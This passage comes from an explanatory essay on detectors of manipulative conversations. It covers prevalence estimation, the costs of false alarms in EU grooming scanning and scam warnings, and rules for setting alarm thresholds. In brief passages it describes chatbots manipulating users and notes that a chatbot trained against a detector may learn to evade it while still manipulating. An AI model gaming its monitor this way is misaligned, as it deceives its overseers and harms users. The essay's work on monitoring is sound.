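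*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses this method every day. Each item's chance of selection depends on its views and its risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item has some chance. Using the risk score made the share of rule-breaking items in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone, depending on the policy.

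Relying too heavily on the score to select items makes estimates less precise. In a simulation where about 0.5% of content broke the rules, weighting selection by the score made the 95% range of estimates 46% narrower. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the range 2.9 times as wide as ordinary score weighting did, even though a fifth of the sampled items now broke the rules. A few items with very small chances of selection carried enough weight to dominate the result.

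### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, so the estimate also has to allow for the labeller's mistakes. The observed rate combines the true cases that the labeller catches with the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening:

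true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a labeller flags 0.2% of conversations, has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and catches 80% of real cases. The true rate is (0.002 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or about 0.125%. Half of the flagged conversations are false alarms, but the labeller also misses 20% of real cases, so the true rate is more than half the flagged rate.

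The corrected rate is sensitive to error in the estimated false-positive rate. If reviewers had checked 10,000 harmless conversations and found ten false alarms, the 95% range for the false-positive rate would be about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.19%. With 100 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations, the range for the corrected rate would narrow to between 0.10% and 0.15%. These ranges do not include uncertainty about recall or the observed rate.

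Dobi and colleagues likewise find that for rare content, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so most checking has to be done on harmless examples. They recommend taking these examples from the same weighted sample, because a labeller may make more mistakes on risky or widely viewed items. Error rates from a convenient test set could make the correction wrong.

The corrected figure for Sharma and colleagues' 1,140 severe cases depends heavily on the unknown error rate. The table assumes a recall of 80%, which would result if the screening model missed 12% of severe cases and Opus 4.5 missed 9% of the rest.

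| False-positive rate among screened conversations | False alarms | Real cases among the 1,140 | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,140 | 0.095% |
| 0.1% | 110 | 1,030 | 0.086% |
| 0.5% | 550 | 590 | 0.049% |
| 1% | 1,100 | 40 | 0.003% |

*Counts are rounded.*

Reviewers could narrow this down by reading 100 of the 1,140 flagged conversations, chosen at random, and counting how many are truly severe. This would take less work than checking thousands of harmless conversations. If 60 were severe, the precision would be between about 50% and 69%. The prevalence would be the observed rate multiplied by precision and divided by recall, which is 0.057% at 60% precision and 80% recall.

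Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from doing this with the main sample. They could read conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, but precision measured on those would probably overstate precision in the main sample. Distortion seems to be more common there, so a larger share of the alarms would be correct.

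## What false alarms and missed cases cost

The harm false alarms do depends on what they trigger, so nobody can work it out from the detector alone. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of one million harmless conversations raises 10,000 false alarms. If it only logs them, hardly any of the users will notice, but if it reports them to the police, thousands of innocent people may become suspects.

### From a silent log to a police report

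| Action | What a false alarm costs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Silent log | The operator keeps a private conversation it had no reason to keep | The user, usually without knowing |
| Changed reply | A refusal or an evasive answer to a legitimate request | The user |
| Warning to the user | An interruption, suspicion of an honest contact, less attention to the next warning | The user and the contact |
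| Human review | Minutes of work, and a stranger reads private messages | The operator and everyone in the conversation |
| Suspension | Lost messages, contacts and sometimes income | The account holder |
| Report to the police | An investigation, perhaps a search, and police time | The suspect, their family and the public |

This order is approximate. Some people would rather see ten needless warnings than have one stranger read their messages. But the actions near the bottom take more resources and are harder to reverse than those near the top. At six minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 false alarms takes 1,000 hours.

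False alarms can do serious harm, as in a case that Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022, though it involved photographs and not dialogue. A father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, the company closed his account, and the police investigated and cleared him. Google still refused to restore the account, which held years of his email and photos.

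Published rates for changed replies are low. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its filters against requests for help with weapons raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The company gave a refusal rate of 0.05% for a 2026 successor.

The harm from missing a case also depends on the action an alarm triggers, because a miss only adds the harm that action would have prevented. If two-thirds of users click past a scam warning, the warning stops at most a third of the scams it flags. A system that holds the payment until someone has checked it prevents more, so each scam it misses results in more avoidable harm.

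### Scanning for grooming in Europe

Private messaging in the EU is the best-documented case, because the law requires companies to report their errors. EU privacy law normally protects the confidentiality of messages, but under temporary rules first adopted in 2021, providers may scan for child sexual abuse images and grooming. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers five companies that did so in 2023 and 2024: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo. Only Yubo reported detecting grooming.

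Grooming detectors rate a conversation on a series of characteristics and combine the ratings into a probability. A moderator reviews the conversation if the probability is above a threshold chosen by the company. In 2024 Yubo's moderators took no action on 13% of the cases flagged as grooming, down from 20% the year before. The Commission therefore gives the tool an "accuracy rate" of 87%, but this figure is its precision. Yubo counted 3,742 cases of solicitation that year. If those are the confirmed cases, moderators reviewed about 4,300 and dismissed about 560.

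A precision of 87% would be remarkable for something rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were grooming and the tool caught half of them, it could reach that precision only by flagging fewer than one in 10,000 harmless conversations. The better of the two models that An and colleagues compared flagged about one in 300. Yubo may use information that a transcript lacks, such as the ages of the two people. Grooming may also be more common on its service, or Yubo may have set the threshold so high that the tool catches only blatant cases. The Commission gives no recall figure, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The precision also depends on the judgement of Yubo's own moderators.

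The Commission also cites a research review in which machine-learning methods detect grooming with 92% accuracy. This is accuracy in the usual sense, not precision. If it meant 92% recall and an 8% false-positive rate, only about 1% of alarms would be correct at a prevalence of one in 1,000. A reader who took the 87% and the 92% for the same measure could misjudge the number of false alarms by a factor of hundreds.

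Meta's error rate, 0.12% in 2024, has yet another definition. It is the number of items Meta restored after an appeal (1,800) divided by the number it acted on (1.5 million), so a wrongful action counts as correct if the user never appealed. Meta restored 2.3% of the roughly 76,900 items that users appealed.

The Commission finds the available data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the scanning is proportionate, then adds that there are no indications that it is disproportionate. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer attacks this as an argument from ignorance. His criticism seems fair, since a company that doesn't measure its errors can't produce evidence of them. The lack of data also prevents critics from proving that the scanning fails.

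### What reaches the police

Most reports go through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that forwards them to the country concerned. Its grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. The rise could reflect more grooming, more detection or more willingness to report.

German police received 205,728 NCMEC reports of all kinds in 2024, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and the other 48% were not. The 48% is closer to one minus precision than to a false-positive rate, but it is not exactly either, because the reports cover images as well as grooming, and a detector may correctly find something that breaks a platform's rules or US law but not German law. It does measure wasted work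 for the police. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the Federal Criminal Police Office was already overwhelmed by the volume, and that it passed cases on to the state authorities only about 16,000 times.

Too many reports can also turn detected cases into missed ones. In 2023 Swedish police had to run a national operation to handle NCMEC reports they had never prioritised, some from 2018. For up to five years, children whose abusers appeared in those reports were no safer than if the detector had flagged nothing. Danish police opened 2,097 cases in 2024 from 10,918 reports, though several reports can concern one case.

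### The critics' arithmetic and the reply

In a 2023 open letter, quoted in the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, academics who oppose the scanning predicted "millions of errors every day" from scanning a single app's messages in the EU. For example, if people send two billion messages a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will raise two million false alarms a day. More than 500 people signed a later letter objecting to "unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates", according to TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors*.

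The Canadian Centre asks what evidence supports the estimate, since the academics themselves complain that nobody has evaluated the detectors objectively. It adds that people made the same prediction about PhotoDNA, which has scanned images for years without a "false positive apocalypse". The question about evidence is a good one, because the critics' total depends on an error rate that nobody has measured on European messages and assumes that every message is scored separately. A service that scored whole conversations, and only those between an adult and a child who don't know each other, would raise far fewer alarms. In 2024 NCMEC forwarded about 950,000 reports concerning the EU, or 2,600 a day, but these were only the reports left after the companies' own checks.

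PhotoDNA is a weaker comparison. It matches images against a database of known abuse material, and the Commission cites an estimate of at most one false match in 50 billion. A grooming detector has no database of known conversations to match, so it has to classify new messages from unknown people, which is difficult for every detector of manipulative dialogue.

Child-protection organisations put more weight on missed cases. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of such groups, calls it a "myth" that detecting new abuse material will produce many false positives, and argues that detecting new material and grooming saves lives. ECPAT calls limiting detection to previously identified images a "profound step backwards", because new victims appear only in new material. This argument can hold even if a detector flags many innocent chats, because someone may think that one rescued child outweighs those false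 alarms, provided that a moderator rather than a police officer reads the chats first.

### The law in December 2026

The temporary rules expired on 3 April 2026, when EU lawmakers failed to agree on an extension. Over 245 organisations condemned the lapse, according to ECLAG's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA*. In July the EU adopted a replacement, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which applies until 3 April 2028. It has several conditions that bear on the cost of errors:

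- It doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted messages or audio.
- A person must confirm suspected grooming before the provider reports it to the police or a child-protection organisation.
- Text scanners may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to deduce the substance of a conversation.
- Users can complain to the provider and go to court.

Having a human confirm each alarm shifts most of the burden of a false alarm from the suspect to the moderator. The condition on text scanners is harder to reconcile with recent research, because a language model that judges a conversation by reading it also works out what the conversation is about.

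Permanent rules, which the Commission proposed in 2022, were still under negotiation in early December. At least nine governments want providers to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament wants searches limited to known material and specific users, and approved in advance. Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. However, the German Bar Association warns that a new proposal by the Irish Council presidency would remove these messages' explicit protection from voluntary scanning, as Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The final round of talks was due on 8 December, and agreement was far from certain. Nearly 600 scientists had by then signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer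 (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

Parliament's position would end false alarms about grooming, but only by giving up grooming detection altogether.

### Scam warnings and the people who ignore them

A warning leaves the decision to the user, so companies can tolerate more errors. Google's Scam Detection, which runs on the phone, alerts users when a call or text conversation begins to resemble a known fraud. Google set it to be off by default for calls and on by default for messages from people outside the user's contacts. In October 2025 the company said Android's defences stopped more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. Meta reported in August 2025 that it had banned 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of the year. These figures count actions taken, so they don't show how many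 of the calls, messages or accounts were legitimate, or how much money the actions saved.

Users start to ignore warnings if they see too many. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which usually come from a badly configured server rather than an attack. They clicked past only 18% of phishing warnings, which are more often right. Firefox users clicked past only 33% of certificate warnings, so design matters too. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and dropped less if its appearance changed.

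Axelsson's worry that operators will stop trusting an alarm therefore also applies to the public. An operator sees hundreds of alarms and can learn how often they are wrong, but most people will get only a handful of scam warnings a year. One false warning about a real call from their bank may make them dismiss the next warning.

### Who pays for missed cases

Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI's annual *Internet Crime Report*. Four kinds of fraud that usually depend on conversation account for about $11.5 billion of it:

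| Fraud | Reported losses, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $6.57 billion |
| Business email compromise | $2.77 billion |
| Fake technical support | $1.46 billion |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $0.67 billion |

These figures leave out victims who were too ashamed to report or never realised what had happened. But they also include frauds that no dialogue detector could have stopped, such as a false invoice sent in a single email, so they don't show what better detection would save.

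Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who were tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Banks therefore have much more reason to accept extra false alarms than a messaging app that carried the whole conversation but owes the victim nothing.

Some missed cases are failures to act on a correct alarm. The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the allegation that the company had flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack but failed to warn the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that other lawsuits accuse OpenAI's global affairs team of overruling recommendations to alert the police, which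 OpenAI denies. The case concerned violence, not manipulation, and the courts have yet to test the claims. If the claims are true, a more sensitive detector would have made no difference, because the failure came between human review and a police report.

Lawsuits like these could push companies to report every doubtful case, because a needless report costs a company little and a missing one could cost it a great deal. The police and the people reported would bear the consequences of the errors. The German and Swedish backlogs suggest that the reports that matter would be delayed.

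### Who gets the false alarms

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations overall, but 10% of those in a dialect that 2% of users write in. That dialect then accounts for a fifth of all false alarms, and the people who write in it are about twelve times as likely as other users to trigger one.

Researchers have found such gaps in related classifiers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) showed that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson et al., 2020) found that a toxicity classifier rated harmless sentences as more toxic when they mentioned a disability. Neither paper tested manipulation detectors,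 but those detectors also learn from labels. An annotator who doesn't know how a family or culture talks about duty may well mark an ordinary appeal to duty as guilt-tripping.

People who have suffered abuse are probably the most exposed to false alarms, because they often quote their abuser's messages when they ask for help. The preamble to the EU's temporary regulation describes confidentiality as a precondition for victims to communicate securely with a trusted adult, a support organisation or a lawyer. It also says that the rules don't govern member states' policies on consensual sexual contact between teenagers, which a scanner could mistake for grooming. If a victim's request for help sets off an alarm, their account of the abuse goes to a moderator they have never met. Some victims who learn that this can happen will stop asking for help in writing, and counts of false alarms won't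 include them.

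## Four rules for choosing the threshold

An operator that knows roughly what its errors cost still needs a way to turn that knowledge into a threshold. Operators use four main rules:

1. Cap the false-positive rate and take the best recall available under the cap.
2. Fix the recall and send every flagged conversation to a second check.
3. Raise an alarm when silence would cost more on average than an alarm.
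4. Raise no alarms about individuals, and use the detector only to measure manipulation and correct the model that causes it.

The first three rules each pick a point on the same ROC curve, so they can lead to the same threshold. But they require different information, and they respond differently when the traffic changes.

### Capping false alarms

A cap on the false-alarm rate makes most sense when a false alarm hurts an innocent person and nobody checks the alarm first. A telephone company that automatically cuts off suspected scam calls might promise to cut off no more than one in 10,000 honest calls. To set that threshold, it needs only a sample of honest calls, which are much easier to collect than scam calls. It doesn't need to know how common scams are or how much harm a lost call does.

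Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it for testing hypotheses. For a cap *α*, the operator solves

maximise recall(*t*), subject to false-positive rate(*t*) ≤ *α*

Both rates fall as the threshold rises, so the answer is the lowest threshold that respects the cap.

Finding that threshold from a sample is harder than it looks. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and chose a threshold on each that kept the sample's error rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Their remedy is a stricter threshold, which breaks the cap with a probability of at most *δ*. It requires a minimum number of harmless examples that the developer has kept out of training:

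*n* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

With *δ* at 5%, this is nearly the same as the rule of three, so a cap of 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless examples. With only that many, the threshold has to equal the highest score in the sample, which may lower recall a lot. With 10,000 harmless examples, the operator can let four score above the threshold, fewer than the ten that a rate of one in 1,000 would suggest.

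Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to chatbots in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor rescores a conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. They calibrated it on whole conversations, so the cap covers a false alarm at any point, and the operator doesn't have to work out how errors on single messages add up. False alarms stayed within the cap on two collections of harmful exchanges. Recall was close to 100% on the first, where the underlying detector had been trained on similar data. It stayed below 80% on the second, where the researchers used Llama Guard, a general safety model.

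A cap therefore guarantees nothing about recall. A program that flagged one conversation in 1,000 at random would satisfy a cap of 0.1%. It's also unclear how to choose the cap, since the 5% common in statistics is only a convention. Tong and colleagues suggest plotting the recall that each cap would allow and choosing from the plot. That is sensible, but an operator who loosens the cap after seeing how much manipulation it would miss has started to weigh missed manipulation against false alarms.

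The guarantee also fails if the harmless conversations in deployment differ from the sample. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) trained two kinds of classifier to detect AI-written text, and both did well on their own test set of student essays. On essays from elsewhere, one wrongly flagged 91% of the human-written ones even at its best setting, while the other flagged 0.7%. Srivastav and colleagues found a similar weakness in their simple classifiers of manipulative chatbot replies, which often flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. Operators can reduce this risk by calibrating on recent traffic and recalibrating when the share of flagged conversations jumps.

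### Fixing recall and checking what the detector flags

This rule follows Peersman and colleagues, who argue that a detector should flag nearly all the real cases and leave people to review what it flags. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm, but nobody looks again at a conversation the detector has passed. As OpenAI says of its own estimates, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

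The operator picks a target recall *r* and uses the highest threshold at which recall is at least *r*. For example, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that an attacker has taken over, sets its main threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores of known attacks. The detector then flags 80% of the attacks in its training data.

The second check has limited capacity, which restricts the detectors that can meet the target. If reviewers can read *K* of *N* conversations,

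highest affordable false-positive rate = (*K*/*N* − prevalence × recall) / (1 − prevalence)

Suppose reviewers can read 5,000 out of a million conversations, one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and the target is 90% recall. The detector's false-positive rate can then be at most 0.41%.

The second check can also be a program. Kim and colleagues built a tool that looks up scientific references in databases and passes only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together, the tool and Sonnet caught 99% of invented references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine ones, compared with 92% and 16% for Sonnet alone. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the tool alongside their benchmark. The result probably also depends on the databases, which supply facts that the reference itself doesn't contain. For a suspicious payment request, the equivalent would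 be a call to the supposed sender. A second model reading the same transcript might well repeat the first one's mistakes.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that a minimum recall has no basis in decision theory. Requiring a model to find 90% of cancers could mean treating a few healthy people or an enormous number. Similarly, a minimum recall for an alarm could take up little or a great deal of reviewers' time. The operator also can't easily check the alarm's recall on live traffic.

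When more conversations are flagged than reviewers can read, the operator has to abandon the target and read only the highest-scoring ones. The threshold then varies with the day's volume, so reviewers might read a conversation on Sunday that they would have skipped on a busier Monday. Defenders of a fixed target can reply that it at least exposes the shortage of reviewers, and that the operator can respond by hiring more or narrowing what it monitors. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting checks to high-value decisions, such as requests for a transfer. Manipulation should be more common there, so reviewers would find more of it for the same effort.

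### Weighing the costs

Neither a cap nor a recall target considers how likely a particular conversation is to be manipulative and what would follow from each mistake. A threshold based on costs does. Suppose a conversation has probability *p* of being manipulative. An alarm costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, and silence costs *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

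*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) sets out this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, not only money. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2.0%, so it can be right to raise an alarm about a conversation that is almost certainly harmless.

The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves an honest one. By these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. The documentation for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, shows how to tune a threshold this way for card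 fraud. A bank could do the same with suspicious calls, using a lower threshold for larger transfers.

Operators have to measure all the costs from the same starting point. Elkan criticises the cost table of a well-known German credit dataset, which assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one. Either rejection leaves the bank's money unchanged, so both should have the same cost. A scam monitor's operator would make a similar mistake by counting a victim's savings both as the cost of a miss and as the benefit of a correct alarm.

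The main objection is that some costs can't be compared, such as those of a needless police visit and a groomed child. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) says that assigning costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral". One workaround it describes is to set the cost of a miss by how rare the cases are, so that at a prevalence of one in 1,000 a miss would count as much as 999 false alarms. But rarity doesn't show how much harm a case does. The workaround also sets the probability threshold equal to the prevalence, which would flag every conversation with an above-average risk.

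Every threshold implies a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, even if nobody states it. If scores are true probabilities, an operator who raises alarms only above 0.80 is treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. Few finance departments would accept that ratio when a miss could mean a fraudulent transfer. Working out the ratio lets people object to it, though it doesn't make the ratio fair.

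The ratio also has to suit the proportion of scams in the traffic. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* defends a result of four false alarms and two missed scams by arguing that a missed scam can do far more harm than a needless warning. If one conversation in 1,000 were a scam, the same error rates would produce about 1,700 false alarms for every miss. The detector would do more good than harm only if a missed scam were at least 27 times as harmful as a false alarm. That seems plausible if a false alarm only puts a warning on a phone screen, but less so if it freezes a bank account.

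### When people disagree about the costs

People may not need to agree on an exact ratio. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method for comparing medical tests across a range of ratios. It calculates a test's net benefit:

net benefit = recall × prevalence − false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Here *w* is C_FP / C_FN, or how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed case. Net benefit is the number of correct alarms minus a penalty for the false ones. A net benefit of 500 per million conversations is as good as 500 correct alarms with no false ones. Raising no alarms has a net benefit of zero, so a detector with a negative net benefit is worse than having no detector.

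The table compares two invented detectors at a prevalence of one in 1,000. Detector A has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, while detector B has 60% and 0.5%.

| One miss is as bad as | Detector A | Detector B | Alarm on every conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | −4,095 | 101 | −98,900 |
| 50 false alarms | −99 | 500 | −18,980 |
| 100 false alarms | 401 | 550 | −8,990 |
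| 500 false alarms | 800 | 590 | −998 |

*Net benefit per million conversations, rounded.*

A privacy campaigner who puts the ratio at 10 and a bank that puts it at 100 can both choose B. Their disagreement would matter only if someone put the ratio above about 150, where A becomes the better choice.

In a medical example from Van Calster and colleagues, doctors from several countries disagreed about how high the risk of malignancy should be before a patient with an ovarian tumour has advanced surgery. Their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A doctor who chooses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a doctor who chooses 40% accepts up to 1.5. A prediction model did better than operating on everyone or on no one at every threshold in that range, so the doctors could agree to use it.

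Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, warn against the common misuse of finding the ratios at which a model does best and then adopting one as the threshold. People should first agree on a reasonable range and only then check whether the model helps within it.

The method doesn't show which of two detectors is better overall when each is better for part of the range. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose averaging the expected cost of errors over the plausible range. This gives a single winner, but the average depends on how much weight each ratio receives, so the privacy campaigner and the bank could disagree about the weights instead.

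### Why a score of 0.95 can mean 2%

Cost thresholds apply to probabilities, and a detector's score often isn't one. A detector is calibrated if, among the conversations it scores at 0.95, 95% are manipulative. Even then, a change in prevalence makes the scores wrong, as it did for the score of 0.9 in the earlier example. The general correction multiplies odds:

odds in deployment = odds from the score × (deployment odds of manipulation / training odds)

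For a detector trained on data that is half manipulative, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a conversation is manipulative. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, the corrected odds are 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 2.0%, so the operator should not flag this conversation.

Small differences between high scores now matter a great deal. A score of 0.99 corresponds to about 9%, and a score of 0.999 to 50%. The operator can correct every score, or convert the probability threshold back into a threshold for raw scores:

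| Prevalence in deployment | Raw score needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.187 |
| 1% | 0.664 |
| 0.1% | 0.952 |
| 0.01% | 0.995 |

*For a detector calibrated on half-and-half data, with a miss costing 50 times as much as a false alarm.*

Elkan proved that the correction is exact if only the base rate has changed. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change label shift and think it describes many clinical settings, since a disease produces similar symptoms wherever it occurs. The assumption is less safe for manipulation, because a rise in scams may come from a script that is new to the detector, and harmless conversations on a companion app differ from those with a coding assistant.

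The scores also have to be calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple kind of classifier, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 even when it ranks cases correctly. A language model asked for a probability may be miscalibrated in a different way. Flores and colleagues note that for a single decision, calibration only has to be right around the threshold. When manipulation is rare, the threshold is at the very top of the scale, where a balanced test set may contain only a handful of harmless conversations.

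### Measuring manipulation without raising alarms

If only one alarm in 50 is correct, acting on an alarm will usually harm or annoy someone for no reason. But the same detector can help estimate how often a chatbot manipulates people. The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts the total number of flagged conversations for the detector's errors, so the operator doesn't need to know which conversations it misjudged. The developer can then retrain the chatbot, which protects future users, including those whose conversations no detector would have flagged.

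OpenAI describes a version of this approach in its work on distressed and emotionally dependent users. It defines a type of harm, measures it, has outside experts review the definitions, changes the model and measures again. Besides measuring live traffic, it tests each model on deliberately difficult conversations. In those about mental health, its automated grader found 92% of the updated model's replies acceptable, up from 27%. Unacceptable replies therefore fell by 89% in the test, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 65% in live traffic. A hard test can evidently show that a change helped without showing how much it helped in live traffic. OpenAI doesn't follow the rule strictly, since it also redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models mid-conversation.

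Estimating rates avoids false accusations, but false positives can still hide a real change. Suppose an update halves manipulation from one conversation in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and the detector has 90% recall. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of conversations flagged falls from 0.190% to 0.145%, a drop that is easy to detect with a million conversations from each version. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it falls from 5.085% to 5.043%, and a drop that small could be due to chance. If the new version also had a warmer tone that raised the false-positive rate to 5.05%, the flagged share would rise instead, and the developer might discard a good update.

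A chatbot trained to lower its score may learn to avoid the phrases that the detector recognises while still manipulating people, so developers need a separate test, preferably with human judges.

The most serious objection is that this rule does nothing for the person in the conversation. If a companion app pressures a user not to leave, that user gets no warning, though a later user may have a better chatbot. The rule is also of little use against human manipulators, such as romance scammers on a messaging service, because the company can't retrain them. It suits developers who control the manipulator and can take no action that would help the user more than it would harm those wrongly flagged. A gentle on-screen warning might well be such an action, even at low precision.

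### Where the rules part

The first three rules differ most clearly when conditions change.

| Change | Capped false-positive rate | Fixed recall | Fixed number of reviews | Cost threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation becomes more common | Same threshold | Same threshold, longer queue | Threshold rises | Threshold falls |
| Harmless conversations look more suspicious | Threshold rises | Same threshold, longer queue | Threshold rises | Threshold rises |
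| Each missed case does more harm | Same threshold | Same threshold | Same threshold | Threshold falls |

*Effect on the raw score needed for an alarm, if the operator measures the change and recalibrates.*

During a wave of scams, an operator that weighs the harm of missed manipulation against the harm of false alarms would lower its threshold and raise more alarms. One with a fixed number of reviewers would raise its threshold just when more people needed help. An operator that caps one of the two error rates would keep its threshold the same. Whether that is stubborn or principled depends on whether one thinks misses and false alarms can be traded against each other.

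Someone who accepts trading false alarms against misses can calculate what any cap implies about how bad each one is. Suppose loosening a cap from 0.1% to 0.2% would catch 20 more cases in a million conversations and add 999 false alarms. An operator that keeps the stricter cap is acting as if a miss were less than 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A defender of caps may answer that innocent people are owed protection from a police report however many others the extra alarms would help, and no calculation can settle that disagreement. But that position seems hard to defend for mild actions such as warnings, because nobody has a strong claim never to see a needless warning.

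Who sets the ratio also matters. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the balance between false alarms and misses is typically subjective and varies between doctors and between patients. In medicine, patients can often choose for themselves because they bear both risks. The same is true of users who get scam warnings on their own phones, so companies could offer them a sensitivity setting. When an alarm leads to a suspension or a police report, a false alarm harms one person and a miss harms another, while the operator may bear neither risk. The operator then has a weak claim to set the ratio alone, and a legislator or regulator would be a better judge.

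Finally, only some of the rules require a known prevalence. An operator can apply a cap or a recall target without knowing the prevalence, but can't then predict the precision or the length of the queue. The cost threshold depends on it directly. In the example above, a score of 0.95 falls just short of an alarm at a prevalence of 0.1%, but at 0.2% the probability of manipulation is 3.7% and the alarm should go off. Published estimates for chatbots are often uncertain by more than a factor of two. An operator without a good estimate could set a provisional cap while measuring the prevalence.

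### What to report

A researcher who publishes a detector usually doesn't know which rule its users will follow. The most common summary scores don't help them choose.

Accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three major 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, used in more than half of the relevant papers. F1 leaves out harmless conversations that the detector correctly passes, and it changes with prevalence. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.94 when half the conversations are manipulative and 0.15 when one in 1,000 is. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on whether a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and on whether the measure either reflects statistical performance alone or properly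 accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both tests, and weighted versions such as F0.5 share its problems.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is more useful, but only for judging how well a detector ranks conversations. It equals the chance that a random manipulative conversation scores higher than a random harmless one. Two detectors can both have an AUC of 0.90 but differ widely in recall at a low false-positive rate. Suppose the first scores 80% of manipulative conversations above every harmless one and can't tell the rest from harmless ones. The second scores every manipulative conversation above 80% of the harmless ones but can't separate them from the other 20%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first has a recall of 80% and the second 0.5%.

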